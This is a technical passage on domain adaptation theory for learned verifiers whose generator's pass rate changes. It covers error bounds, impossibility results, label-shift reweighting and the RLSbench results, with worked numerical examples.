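E_T|h − f_T| ≤ E_T|h − f_S| + E_T|f_S − f_T|

E_T|h − f_S| ≤ E_S|h − f_S| + TV(P_S(Z), P_T(Z))

Switching domains before switching labelling functions gives the same bound with E_S|f_S − f_T|, hence the minimum.

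The published theorem replaces total variation with a smaller divergence based on the predictor class H. Its proof applies that divergence to f_S and f_T as well as to h, so the labelling functions must also belong to H, but the theorem omits this condition. If H contains only "accept everything" and "reject everything", the divergence is zero for any two domains, and under covariate shift the last term is zero too. The theorem would then imply that rejecting everything is no worse on the target than on the source. But if the pass rate is 30% on the source and 80% on the target, the error rises from 30% to 80%. A similar bound in *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) avoids this problem by using total variation.

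The labelling term can make the bound tighter than λ* does. For the earlier verifier that registered only clean arithmetic, the term is about 3%, and the bound falls from 96% to 71%. For the length verifier, the first two terms are zero and the labelling term is 100%. For a verifier that keeps soundness, all three are zero. So only the labelling term distinguishes this verifier from the useless length verifier, and calculating it requires f_T, and therefore labels from the new generator.

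### Overlap instead of equal densities

Johansson and colleagues also argue that equal densities are more than adaptation needs. If the old generator produced some of every kind of output that the new one produces, a learner can give more weight to the kinds that have become common. Their bound, for the error rate, is

ε_T(h∘g) ≤ E_S[ w(z) · 1(h(z) ≠ Y) ] + d_supp + η

The weight w(z) is p_T(z)/p_S(z) where the source density is above a chosen threshold, and 1 elsewhere. The support term d_supp adds up how far the target density exceeds the source density where the source density is below the threshold. It is zero if the source covers the target well enough, even if their proportions differ greatly. The last term, η, is the change in target error caused by information the feature map dropped. It is zero for an invertible map and can be negative. Only η requires target labels.

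In the earlier example with pass rates of 30% and 80%, every kind of output from the new generator made up at least a tenth of the old generator's outputs. With a threshold at or below that level, d_supp is zero, and the three sets of features compare as follows:

| Features encode | Weighted source error | η | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and overlooked cases | 0% | 0% | 0% |
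| Arithmetic only | 24.5% | −6.5% | 18% |
| Nothing | 30% | +50% | 80% |

Minimising the weighted source error leads to the perfect features without any target labels, whereas minimising source error plus divergence led to the empty features.

Johansson and colleagues tested the argument on handwritten digits. They kept all ten digits in the source and removed progressively more from the target. Training on the source alone should do well because the source covers everything in the target, but DANN's target accuracy fell steadily as they removed digits. Removing digits also changes the mix of labels, which itself harms alignment. When they kept DANN's features and refitted only the label head on target labels, accuracy came close to that of a network trained entirely on target labels. DANN's features had therefore kept most of the information about the target digits, but the head fitted to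 the source did not use it correctly. Real networks may lose less information than the constructed examples suggest.

The length verifier fails even though the domains overlap completely on the length feature. Both computable terms are zero, but η is 100%. Adding soundness to the features preserves the lost information, but the domains then no longer overlap, because the old generator never wrote a short, sound solution. The same conflict arises with real verifiers, since two generators rarely write the same long solution word for word. Their outputs can overlap only in features that merge many texts, and this merging can discard information needed to verify a solution.

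### Why no algorithm can choose without target labels

The old labels in the length example fit two rules, "correct solutions are long" and "correct solutions are sound". The rules give different answers for every output of the new generator, and more old labels or more unlabelled new outputs would not help us choose between them. Johansson and colleagues state the general principle that target labels are not identifiable if two labelling rules fit the source data, the target inputs and all the assumptions, but give different predictions on the target. This applies to every algorithm, whether or not it aligns features. Even assuming that some perfectly aligned feature predicts correctness in both domains is not enough, because we can't tell from the available data whether that feature is length or soundness.

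*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) turned this kind of argument into theorems. A small divergence d_HΔH and a small joint error λ* are together sufficient for adaptation. If covariate shift replaces either condition, there are domains where any algorithm, however many source labels and unlabelled target inputs it gets, can face a labelling rule that gives it a target error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

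The proof for small divergence places source inputs at odd multiples of a tiny step and target inputs at even multiples. The predictors are thresholds on the line, which can't separate such finely interleaved points, so the divergence is tiny. All source labels are 0. The target labels may be all 0 or all 1, and covariate shift holds either way because no input occurs in both domains. Any predictor's target errors in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

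The covariate shift assumption, that the same input has the same label distribution in both domains, only weakly constrains a verifier that reads full solutions, because the same text rarely appears twice. A fixed rule for correctness helps only if the verifier has learned that rule rather than another that fits the source labels equally well.

As a warning about reweighting, the same paper describes two tasks with identical source data and identical unlabelled target inputs. Reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to 0% in one task and raises it from 0% to 100% in the other.

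These are worst cases, and they ignore what a developer might reasonably believe beforehand, such as that length doesn't make a solution correct. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) accounts for such beliefs by averaging over the situations a learner might face, weighted by probability. It measures difficulty by U, the average entropy of a target input's label given everything the learner has observed. With two possible labels, any learner's expected error is at least U²/4 + e², where e is the lowest expected error any learner can reach.

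If the length rule and the soundness rule are equally likely, U is 1 bit, and e and the bound are both 50%. If the soundness rule has a 95% probability, the best expected error is 5%. The improvement comes entirely from the prior belief that the soundness rule is more likely. A developer may well hold that belief, but standard domain-invariant training has no term for it.

### What can rescue the method

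Adaptation can become possible under further assumptions, such as that the classes form clusters. Suppose the new generator's correct and incorrect solutions form two well-separated groups in feature space, and the old verifier is right about most of each group. Giving every solution its group's majority verdict then removes the remaining errors. But if the verifier is wrong about most of each group, as the length verifier is, this raises the error or leaves it unchanged.

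Another approach is to preserve information. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that a reconstruction loss, which penalises features from which a network can't rebuild the input, would limit η. However, a strictly invertible map can't increase overlap. Invertibility also doesn't determine which parts of the two domains belong together. For example, flipping the interval (0, 1) end to end is invertible and leaves a uniform distribution unchanged, but that flip is the only difference between the fold that fails and the one that works.

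Side information can rule out such flips. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) describes earlier work that matches many conditional distributions, one for each value of a label or attribute, instead of one overall distribution. This requires annotating every sample. For a verifier, the problem being solved could serve as an annotation that is already available. Suppose both generators pass 90% of the time on an easy problem and 10% on a hard one. On the easy problem, 90% of the old solutions are long but only 10% of the new ones are, while 90% are sound in both cases. Matching the distributions separately for each problem would therefore reject length and keep soundness. This would stop working as soon as the new generator improved on the hard problem.

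The causal structure also determines what training should hold constant across domains. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) distinguishes three structures. Training should match the overall feature distribution only under the first. Under the second, it should match the feature distribution within each label, and under the third, it should keep the probability of the label given the features the same. The wrong choice can increase reliance on spurious features. A verifier seems closest to the third structure, since sound reasoning makes a solution correct and a better generator reasons soundly more often. Checking that the probability of correctness given the features stays the same requires labeled solutions from at least two generators.

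Those labels could come from several old generators. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) proves that several labelled sources can identify the target labels under certain assumptions, one of which is that the conditional distributions in all domains, including the target, belong to a low-dimensional family. If even one old generator wrote long, flawed solutions, the length rule would make errors in training. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) also proves identifiability, using a single source, but it assumes that the target has the same support as the source, which is not true in the length example.

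A few labels from the new generator are more dependable than any of these assumptions. In the length example, one such label rules out the wrong rule. Less extreme cases need more labels. If two candidate verifiers disagree on some outputs and the better one is right in 75% of the disagreements, grading 25 of them at random and choosing the verifier that is right more often picks the better one more than 99% of the time. *A theory of learning from different domains* shows how to weight source error against target error when training on both source and target labels, given the divergence, the two sample sizes and the complexity of the predictor class.

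## How much error does alignment force when pass rates differ?

A verifier with perfectly aligned features accepts the same share of outputs from both generators. If the generators' true pass rates are 30% and 80%, the verifier's error rates on the two must add up to at least 50%. This is true of every method that achieves perfect alignment, however much data it has.

To see why, write π_S and π_T for the pass rates in the source and the target, and a_S and a_T for the shares of outputs that the verifier accepts. The verdict depends only on the features, so features with the same distribution give the same acceptance rate, a_S = a_T = q. And a verifier that accepts too many or too few outputs has to be wrong about some of them. If 80 of 100 outputs are correct and it accepts 30, it has rejected at least 50 correct ones. In general, with h(Z) = 1 for "accept",

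ε = E|h(Z) − Y| ≥ |E[h(Z)] − E[Y]| = |a − π|

Adding up the two domains gives

ε_S + ε_T ≥ |q − π_S| + |q − π_T| ≥ |π_T − π_S|

So the joint error is at least the difference in pass rates, and the larger of the two error rates is at least half that difference.

This version of the argument comes from research on fairness. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, consider a classifier that makes decisions about two groups, such as men and women. Demographic parity requires it to give both groups favourable decisions at the same rate. Some developers pursue parity by training features from which a discriminator can't tell the groups apart, much as DANN does with domains. Zhao and Gordon show how much error this forces when the groups have different base rates, which correspond to the pass rates here.

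When pass rates differ, an output's correctness is evidence of which generator produced it. Suppose the old generator's pass rate is 30% and the new one's is 80%. Guessing "new" whenever a perfect verifier accepts an output, and "old" otherwise, is right for 80% of the new outputs and 70% of the old ones, or 75% on average. A discriminator could make the same guesses from any features that determine correctness perfectly, so features that keep every discriminator at chance can't determine it perfectly.

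### The cost at 30% and 80%

Suppose training leaves no source error. The verifier then accepts 30% of the old generator's outputs, and alignment makes it accept 30% of the new generator's outputs too, although 80% of the new generator's outputs are correct. In the best case, all 30 outputs it accepts out of 100 are correct. Its true negative rate is 100%, but its true positive rate is only 37.5%, and half of its verdicts are wrong. In the worst case, the 30 include all 20 wrong outputs, and 90 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. The proof guarantees only that at least half of the verdicts are wrong.

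A developer who only wants to filter outputs might tolerate the best case, since every output that passes is correct. The best case is less acceptable in reinforcement learning, because the policy would get no reward for 50 of its 80 correct outputs.

When the pass rate falls, for instance because the target problems are harder, the forced errors are wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. If the pass rate is 80% on the source and 30% on the target, an aligned verifier with no source error accepts 80 of every 100 target outputs. At least 50 of these are wrong, so its true negative rate is at most 29%. At most 37.5% of the accepted outputs are correct, compared with 30% of all target outputs.

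In that example, the verifier that registers only clean arithmetic has a joint error of 28%, while any verifier with perfectly aligned features would have a joint error of at least 50%. The crude verifier can fall below 50% because its features are far from aligned.

Real differences in pass rate can be nearly as large. Between the weak and strong generators in the study by Singh and colleagues, the difference was 16 to 33 percentage points, depending on the pair. For a verifier that judges single solutions, perfect alignment would force a joint error at least that large. (Their judges compared two solutions at a time, a case that needs a separate analysis.)

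### Partial alignment

DANN usually stops short of perfect alignment, because the label loss pulls the other way. Zhao and Gordon's correction for this is simple. If the acceptance rates differ, the verifier can follow the pass rates that much more closely. And since "the verifier accepts" is one event in feature space, the acceptance rates can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the feature distributions:

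ε_S + ε_T ≥ |π_T − π_S| − |a_S − a_T| ≥ |π_T − π_S| − TV(P_S(Z), P_T(Z))

The total variation distance equals 1 − 2·err, where err is the average error of the best possible discriminator. If that discriminator is wrong 40% of the time, the distance is 0.2, and a verifier for generators with pass rates of 30% and 80% has a joint error of at least 30%. The bound reaches zero once the discriminator is right 75% of the time, the same accuracy it could reach by guessing the generator from perfect verdicts alone.

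A trained discriminator can underestimate this distance, so using its error in the formula can overstate how much error alignment forces. Weak measures of distance can cause the same problem. For example, with pass rates of 30% and 70%, covariance matching would not penalize a perfect verdict, because its variance is the same in both domains.

The version with acceptance rates is more practical because a developer can count how many outputs the verifier accepts. Estimating the new generator's pass rate requires labels, but not many. If the true rate is 80%, grading 100 random outputs will usually give an estimate within eight percentage points of it. The target error is then at least the difference between the pass rate and the acceptance rate, whatever the features are. For example, a verifier that accepts 30% of outputs from a generator with a pass rate near 80% misjudges at least roughly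 half of them.

Zhao and Gordon tested their result on 1994 census records by predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rate was 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 19.7 percentage points. They trained an ordinary network, then added a discriminator trained to predict gender from the last hidden layer, with increasing weight on the adversarial loss. In the table, the lower bound is 19.7 minus the difference in acceptance rates, where "accept" means predicting an income of at least $50,000.

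| Adversarial weight | Difference in acceptance rates | Lower bound on joint error | Actual joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 0.8 | 27.5 |
| 0.1 | 19.0 | 0.7 | 27.8 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 28.6 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16.5 | 29.5 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 16.9 | 36.0 |

The joint error rises with the adversarial weight, as Zhao and Gordon expected, but the table also shows that the bound is not very informative for a task with many errors to begin with. Between no adversarial training and a weight of 5, the lower bound rises by nearly 16 points and the actual joint error by only 2. The bound is a minimum for the total error, and the network was already making enough errors to exceed it, so those errors only had to shift to bring the acceptance rates closer together.

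Raising the weight from 5 to 50 barely changes the acceptance rates but adds 6.5 points to the joint error, and the bound accounts for almost none of that increase. Strong adversarial training evidently damaged the features in other ways, and it might do the same to a verifier.

This was also an easier setting than domain adaptation, because the network was trained on income labels for both groups and could trade off errors between them. A verifier is trained on labels only for the old generator's outputs. This keeps errors on those outputs low, so most of the forced error is likely to fall on the new generator's outputs.

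### The Jensen–Shannon version

Zhao and colleagues proved the better-known lower bound in the same paper as the folded line. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, the square root of the divergence JS that a perfect discriminator measures in DANN. Taking the square root makes it a true distance, so it satisfies the triangle inequality. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 to 1.

The proof starts from the verdicts, whose distributions can't be further apart than those of the features. Imagine tossing a fair coin to choose a generator and then drawing one of its outputs. The divergence JS between the two feature distributions is the information, in bits, that the features carry about the coin. The verdict Ŷ is computed from the features alone, so it can't carry more:

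d_JS(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) ≤ d_JS(Z_S, Z_T)

Within one domain, the error rate limits how far the verdicts can be from the true labels. The divergence is never larger than the total variation distance, which for two binary variables is the difference in how often they equal 1. This difference is |a − π|, and the short proof has already shown that it is at most ε. Hence

d_JS(Y, Ŷ) ≤ √ε

The triangle inequality then leads from the source labels to the source verdicts, on to the target verdicts, and finally to the target labels:

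d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ √ε_S + d_JS(Z_S, Z_T) + √ε_T

Since √ε_S + √ε_T is at most √(2(ε_S + ε_T)), rearranging gives the theorem, which applies whenever the labels are at least as far apart as the features:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ · ( d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T) )²

For pass rates of 30% and 80%, the divergence between the labels is the entropy of their average, 55%, minus the average of their entropies:

JS = H(0.55) − ½ · ( H(0.3) + H(0.8) ) = 0.993 − 0.802 = 0.191 bits

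With perfectly aligned features, the theorem therefore gives a lower bound of only 0.096 on the joint error, compared with 0.5 from the short proof. With natural logarithms, the theorem's bound would be about 0.066.

Two steps in the derivation lose most of the difference. Replacing the total variation distance with the divergence reduces 0.5 to 0.191. The last inequality then halves the result, because it is tight only when the two error rates are equal. If the source error is known to be zero, a developer can skip that inequality and use the line above the theorem, which gives a target error of at least 0.191.

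The theorem is weakest when the pass rate changes only slightly, because the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the difference. The next table keeps the old pass rate at 30% and assumes perfect alignment. The last column gives the highest true positive rate that a verifier with no errors on the old outputs can reach on the new ones.

| New pass rate | Joint error, short proof | Joint error, Jensen–Shannon | Highest true positive rate |
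|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | at least 10% | at least 0.4% | 75% |
| 60% | at least 30% | at least 3.3% | 50% |
| 80% | at least 50% | at least 9.6% | 37.5% |
| 95% | at least 65% | at least 18.5% | 32% |

The table's rows, from top to bottom, could describe a policy during successful reinforcement learning while the verifier stays aligned to the original outputs. As the policy improves, the verifier must reject more of the policy's correct outputs.

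With perfect alignment, the Jensen–Shannon lower bound on error is at most half the total variation bound from the short proof. Under partial alignment, it can occasionally be higher. For example, if the pass rates are 0% and 50%, and the only feature is 1 for 25% of the old outputs and 75% of the new ones, the total variation bound is zero and the Jensen–Shannon bound is 0.8%. Such gains are too small to matter in practice, so there is little reason to use the more complicated bound for a verifier. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not necessarily the tightest.

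### More classes, separate encoders and CDAN

A verifier might have more than two verdicts, such as "correct", "incomplete" and "wrong". Tachet des Combes and colleagues extend the Jensen–Shannon theorem to any number of classes, mainly by showing that the total variation distance between the distributions of true and predicted labels is still at most the error rate. The short proof therefore also extends to more classes if we replace the difference in pass rates with the total variation distance between the two domains' label distributions.

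Giving each generator its own feature map, as some adaptation methods do, does not lower the bound either. Zhao and colleagues prove the same bound for this case. The short proof also applies, because it assumes only that the aligned features pass through the same label head.

CDAN does not escape the bound, although its discriminator receives the features together with the predictions. The discriminator's two input vectors, pz and (1 − p)z, add up to z. If their joint distribution is the same in both domains, so is the distribution of z, and the acceptance rates must again be equal. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove the corresponding Jensen–Shannon bound for CDAN and point out that the domains can become indistinguishable to its discriminator only if the classifier mislabels some examples.

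The proof covers any internal quantity from which the network computes its prediction, so a developer can't avoid the problem by aligning an earlier layer, several layers at once or the final predictions.

### Digit classifiers that got worse with training

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect in image classifiers, using three sets of digit images, MNIST (handwritten), USPS (from scanned American mail) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The frequency of each digit differs between the sets. They shrank the images to 16 by 16 greyscale pixels, trained DANN on four source–target pairs with one small convolutional network, and tracked its accuracy on the target test images.

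On all four pairs, target accuracy rose for fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. A developer without target labels would have seen only the rising source accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues ran two more experiments in which the label distributions were less alike. In one, they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and adapted to the full USPS set. In the other, they kept only zeros and ones, a two-class problem like a verifier's, and removed 70% of the zeros from the source. The decline was stronger in both cases, and much larger than the variation across five runs. If the digits had been equally common before the removal, perfect alignment would force a joint error of at least about 27% in either experiment.

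The results fit the theory, but the Jensen–Shannon theorem is too loose to predict a visible decline on the original data. Tachet des Combes and colleagues report a divergence of 0.0066 between the label distributions of MNIST and USPS, which forces a joint error of about 0.3%. A divergence that small allows a total variation distance of up to about 12%, so the short proof might account for considerably more error. It can't account for everything, because alignment may also match the wrong classes, as in the folded line, even when the labels are perfectly balanced. Zhao and colleagues report no runs with matched label distributions, which would separate the two causes.

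Tachet des Combes and colleagues come closer to doing so. They adapted from MNIST to USPS and from USPS to MNIST, first with the full source dataset and then with 70% of the examples removed from the first half of its classes. The cut lowered DANN's average accuracy from 93.2% to 83.2%. A network without adaptation lost only 1.5 points, from 77.2% to 75.7%, so having less data is unlikely to explain DANN's loss. In 100 further tasks built from the same two datasets, the accuracy of both DANN and CDAN fell sharply as the source and target label distributions differed more.

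They also saw DANN's accuracy decline after a few epochs on the reduced digits, and traced it to classes that were more common in the target than in the source. DANN mapped some examples of these classes onto classes that were rarer in the target. For a verifier with a rising pass rate, DANN would map correct new outputs onto incorrect old ones. The decline disappeared when they reweighted the source classes to match the target, which is good evidence that the difference in class frequencies caused it.

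*Anomaly Detection with Domain Adaptation* (Yang, Soltani Bozchalooi and Darve, 2020) also reports a rise and decline, with performance on the target peaking after around five epochs. Its detector learns features shared by two domains and then separates normal images from abnormal ones. The paper explains the pattern with the Jensen–Shannon bound in its form for perfect alignment, but this explanation is doubtful. The bound concerns the error rate of yes-or-no verdicts, whereas the paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that an abnormal image gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of abnormal images or on any threshold, so the detector could have become worse at ranking for some other reason.

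### Would the verifier do better without alignment?

The bound applies to the sum of the source and target errors, so it doesn't by itself rule out an aligned verifier that is perfect on the new generator. With pass rates of 30% and 80%, a verifier that accepts 80% of all outputs could have a target error of zero and a source error of 50%. Training on the old generator's labels discourages this outcome, because the label loss penalises every source error. Giving up accuracy on the source also doesn't guarantee a low target error, since the features that encode nothing had a source error of 30% and still led to a target error of 80%.

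The bound also doesn't prove that an unaligned verifier would do better. Suppose the few old solutions with headings were all wrong, the old verifier learned to reject anything with headings, and the new generator always uses them. The verifier makes no errors on the old outputs but rejects all the new ones, so its target error is 80%. Alignment would force it to accept 30% of the new outputs. If these were all correct, the target error would fall to 50%.

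The experiments by Tachet des Combes and colleagues show both outcomes. They reduced the source classes in the same way in four groups of image tasks, and DANN had a higher average accuracy than the unadapted network in all four:

| Tasks with reduced source classes | No adaptation | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 75.7% | 83.2% |
| Synthetic to real images (VisDA) | 49.0% | 52.9% |
| Office objects (Office-31) | 75.7% | 76.2% |
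| Home and office objects (Office-Home) | 51.3% | 51.8% |

On Office-31, DANN did worse than the unadapted network on five of the six tasks, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Its average was higher only because it gained 7 points on the sixth.

All these figures are also each network's best test accuracy at any point in training. Finding that point requires target labels, which a developer in this situation doesn't have. A developer who trained DANN until the source loss and the discriminator stabilized could end up well past the peak, with a verifier worse than the one they started from.

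## Can reweighting repair alignment, and what do benchmarks show?

When pass rates differ between domains, alignment forces errors because some correct outputs have to share features with wrong ones. One repair is to match correct outputs with correct ones and wrong outputs with wrong ones, while letting their proportions differ between domains. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call this condition generalized label shift (GLS), and they built an algorithm that tries to satisfy it without target labels.

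### Matching features within each label

A feature map g satisfies GLS if

P_S(Z | Y = y) = P_T(Z | Y = y) for every label y

This is label shift in the features instead of the raw inputs. Two generators can write very different prose, as long as g removes the differences between their correct solutions and between their wrong ones.

A perfect verdict satisfies GLS even when the two generators' pass rates differ, but in that case it breaks overall alignment. GLS alone doesn't make a verifier accurate, because a feature map that gives every output the same vector also satisfies it. GLS does give the verifier the same true positive rate and the same true negative rate on both generators, because the verdict depends only on the features.

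Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove two upper bounds. Their Theorem 3.1 holds for any classifier with k possible labels, whether or not GLS holds:

|ε_S − ε_T| ≤ ‖P_S(Y) − P_T(Y)‖₁ · BER_S + 2(k − 1) · Δ

The first factor is the sum of the absolute changes in label proportions, which for a verifier is twice the difference in pass rates. BER_S is the source error rate on the worst class. The paper calls it the balanced error rate, a term that usually means the average over classes. For a verifier, Δ is the larger of the changes in true positive rate and true negative rate between generators. Measuring Δ requires target labels, but Δ is zero under GLS.

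Theorem 3.2 says that under GLS

ε_S + ε_T ≤ 2 · BER_S

This holds because each domain's error rate is an average of its per-class error rates, which GLS makes the same in both domains, and none of them exceeds BER_S. So if a verifier has a true positive rate of 95% and a true negative rate of 90% on the old generator, its error rate on the new one is at most 10%, even if the pass rate has risen from 30% to 80%.

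### Estimating the pass rate from the verdicts

Matching within each label directly would require target labels. But if GLS holds, the target features are just the source classes mixed in new proportions:

P_T(Z) = Σ_y w_y · P_S(Z, Y = y), where w_y = P_T(Y = y) / P_S(Y = y)

The algorithm therefore weights the source examples by w and aligns the target with the result. If 30% of the old outputs and 80% of the new ones are correct, each correct old output counts 2.67 times and each wrong one 0.29 times. The reweighted old outputs are then also 80% correct, so matching the new outputs to them doesn't force any error.

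The weights w come from the classifier's confusion matrix C on the source and its predictions on the target. Let C_{y,y′} be the share of source examples with predicted label y and true label y′, and let μ_y be the share of target examples with predicted label y. Under GLS, μ = Cw, so w = C⁻¹μ.

For a verifier, this amounts to solving one equation. If it accepts a share a_T of the new outputs, then

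a_T = π_T · TPR + (1 − π_T) · (1 − TNR)

π_T = ( a_T − (1 − TNR) ) / ( TPR + TNR − 1 )

where TPR and TNR are its true positive and true negative rates on the old generator. The verifier with rates of 95% and 90%, for instance, might accept 78% of the new outputs. The formula gives (0.78 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.80, which is the right answer if the rates haven't changed.

Inverting a matrix of noisy estimates is unstable, so the algorithm minimises ½‖μ − Cw‖² instead, with the constraints that no weight is negative and that the reweighted source proportions add up to 1. It updates the weights once per epoch:

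```
w[y] = 1 for every label y

for each epoch:
  for each batch:
    train g, h and q as in DANN, except:
      multiply each source term of L_domain by w[y]
      weight L_label so that every class counts equally
    add the predictions to C (source) and mu (target)
  w_new = least-squares solution for C and mu
  w = 0.5 * w_new + 0.5 * w
```

The equal weighting of classes in the label loss serves to lower BER_S. The same change works for CDAN.

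Aligning the target with the reweighted source doesn't by itself guarantee GLS. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that it does so if the weights are correct and each label has its own region of feature space that is the same in both domains. For a verifier, the second condition requires features that already separate the new generator's correct solutions from its wrong ones, which is what the developer wanted training to produce.

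Reweighting clearly improved target accuracy on image tasks. The table shows the gain in percentage points, first on the original datasets and then on the ones with reduced source classes.

| Tasks | DANN, original | DANN, reduced | CDAN, original | CDAN, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.8 | 9.3 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| VisDA | 1.6 | 7.3 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Office-31 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Office-Home | 2.7 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 5.0 |

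On the 100 digit tasks with varying class proportions, reweighted DANN beat plain DANN every time, by 6.6 points on average. With the true weights, the average gain was 8.1 points. Almost all of the benefit comes from reweighting the domain loss, which drives alignment. On the reduced digits, applying the true weights only to the domain loss raised DANN's accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while reweighting only the label loss raised it to 84.5%.

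The experiments again used target labels to choose the stopping points. The reduced datasets also suit the method, because removing images at random from a class changes how common the class is but not what its members look like. A stronger generator changes both how many solutions are wrong and what kind of wrong solutions it produces.

### When the new generator makes subtler mistakes

Zhou and colleagues measured one verifier's true negative rate as 0.68 on one generator and 0.17 on another. This example treats the first as the old generator and the second as the new one. It assumes that the verifier's true positive rate is 0.9 on both and that the new generator's true pass rate is 80%.

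The verifier accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 83% of the wrong ones:

a_T = 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.83 = 0.886

The inversion uses the old true negative rate, because that is the only one the developer knows:

estimated pass rate = (0.886 − 0.32) / (0.9 + 0.68 − 1) = 0.566 / 0.58 ≈ 0.976

The estimated share of correct outputs is 97.6%, but the true share is 80%. The uncorrected acceptance rate, 88.6%, is closer to the true share.

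The estimate barely depends on the new generator's quality. If the generator's true pass rate is π, the estimate is about 0.88 + 0.12π. A generator that never wrote a correct solution would get an estimate of 88%, and one with a pass rate of 50% would get 94%.

The acceptance rate alone can't reveal the error, since a pass rate of 97.6% with a true negative rate of 0.68 would produce the same 88.6%. The full features contain more evidence, and a discriminator might well detect from them that the new outputs don't look like any mixture of old correct and old wrong ones. But alignment trains g to remove the differences that such a discriminator would use.

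Training can then preserve this error. If the verifier has no source error and the new outputs align perfectly with old outputs weighted to be 97.6% correct, it accepts 97.6% of the new outputs. Only 80% of them are correct, so at least 17.6% of its verdicts are wrong, and its true negative rate is at most 12%. The next estimate of the share of correct outputs will be 97.6% again. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that, once the source error is zero and the features match under some set of weights, the estimate returns those same weights, even if they are wrong. They note that this stability doesn't imply convergence to the true weights.

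Even so, 17.6% is well below the 50% that unweighted alignment would force if the old pass rate was 30%, so reweighting may still improve on plain DANN here. But the errors it forces are all wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the developer's estimate suggests that there are hardly any wrong outputs.

Theorem 3.1 still holds in this example, but its bound is too loose to be useful. With an old pass rate of 30%, the upper bound on the difference between the two error rates is 134%. The actual error rates, 25.4% and 24.6%, are almost the same because the higher pass rate offsets the collapse in the true negative rate. To correct the estimate, a developer would need the new true negative rate, which requires graded outputs from the new generator. But a random sample of those outputs would give the pass rate directly, without inverting a matrix.

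### Relaxing the match instead

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, avoid estimating the label proportions. They ask only that the target density never exceed the source density by more than a chosen factor:

p_T(z) / p_S(z) ≤ 1 + β for every z

Setting β = 0 gives exact alignment. A larger β allows some kinds of output to become more common, which is similar to Johansson and colleagues' argument that overlap is enough. A perfect verifier is possible only if 1 + β is at least as large as both π_T/π_S and (1 − π_T)/(1 − π_S). If the pass rate is 30% in the source domain (π_S) and 80% in the target domain (π_T), β must be at least 1.67.

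One way to train this is to rank the source examples in each batch by the discriminator's score for how closely they resemble target examples, and to use only the top 1/(1 + β) of them in the domain loss. With β = 1.67, that is 37.5% of the old outputs. Ideally, out of every 100 old outputs, these would be all 30 correct ones and 7.5 of the wrong ones, which matches the new generator's ratio of correct to wrong outputs. Wu and colleagues also adapt the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance in a similar way.

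If β is too small, alignment still forces errors, but a large β lets a source error count up to 1 + β times on the target. The right value depends on the new pass rate, which the developer doesn't know.

Wu and colleagues kept all ten handwritten digits in the source (MNIST) and only five in the target (USPS). When the target held the digits 0 to 4, accuracy was 74.3% without adaptation, 50.0% with DANN, and between 71.6% and 81.0% with six relaxed versions. With the digits 5 to 9, it was 59.5% without adaptation, 28.2% with DANN, and between 48.7% and 67.5% with the relaxed versions. Relaxing the match recovered most of the accuracy lost with DANN, but with a poor choice of version or β, accuracy was still lower than without adaptation.

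Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bad alignments can also satisfy their objective, and that guaranteeing a good one is an open problem for every domain-adversarial method they know of. They prove that alignment will be good under further assumptions, mainly that the target inputs form clusters with one label each and that every cluster overlaps with the source. A strong generator's polished but wrong solutions could easily violate these assumptions, since they may resemble the old generator's correct solutions more than its wrong ones.

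### Benchmarks with changing label proportions

In standard adaptation benchmarks such as Office-Home, DomainNet and U-WILDS (the 2021 extension of WILDS with unlabelled data), label proportions change little or not at all between domains. A method can do well on them and still fail when the pass rate changes.

Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *RLSbench* to fill this gap. They took 14 datasets of images, tables and text that already differed between domains, and resampled the target data to shift its label proportions randomly, with increasing severity. They tested 13 adaptation methods on the resulting 560 source-target pairs, training more than 30,000 models. They chose when to stop training each model by its accuracy on held-out source data, as a developer without target labels might.

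When label proportions changed little, adaptation often beat training on the source alone. At the most severe setting, almost every method's performance dropped below it, and the reweighted versions of DANN and CDAN often fell below it too. Average accuracy on the image datasets, over all levels of severity, was as follows:

| Method | As published | With two corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 68.9% | 69.0% |
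| DANN | 70.9% | 71.8% |
| Reweighted DANN | 70.8% | – |
| CDAN | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| Reweighted CDAN | 71.5% | – |
| FixMatch | 73.4% | 74.1% |

The large gains from reweighting do not appear in this comparison. One reason is that these averages include many mild shifts, where reweighting has little to correct. Another is probably that nobody used target labels to pick the best epoch. The averages also hide big differences between datasets. DANN gained 16 points on VisDA and lost 9 on satellite images.

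The results in the last column use two simple corrections. During training, Garg and colleagues balance the classes in the source and resample the target so that its predicted labels are balanced too. Afterwards, they multiply the classifier's probability for each label by that label's estimated share of the target, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Training on the source alone gets only the second correction. FixMatch, which did best, trains on its own confident predictions for the target and doesn't align features.

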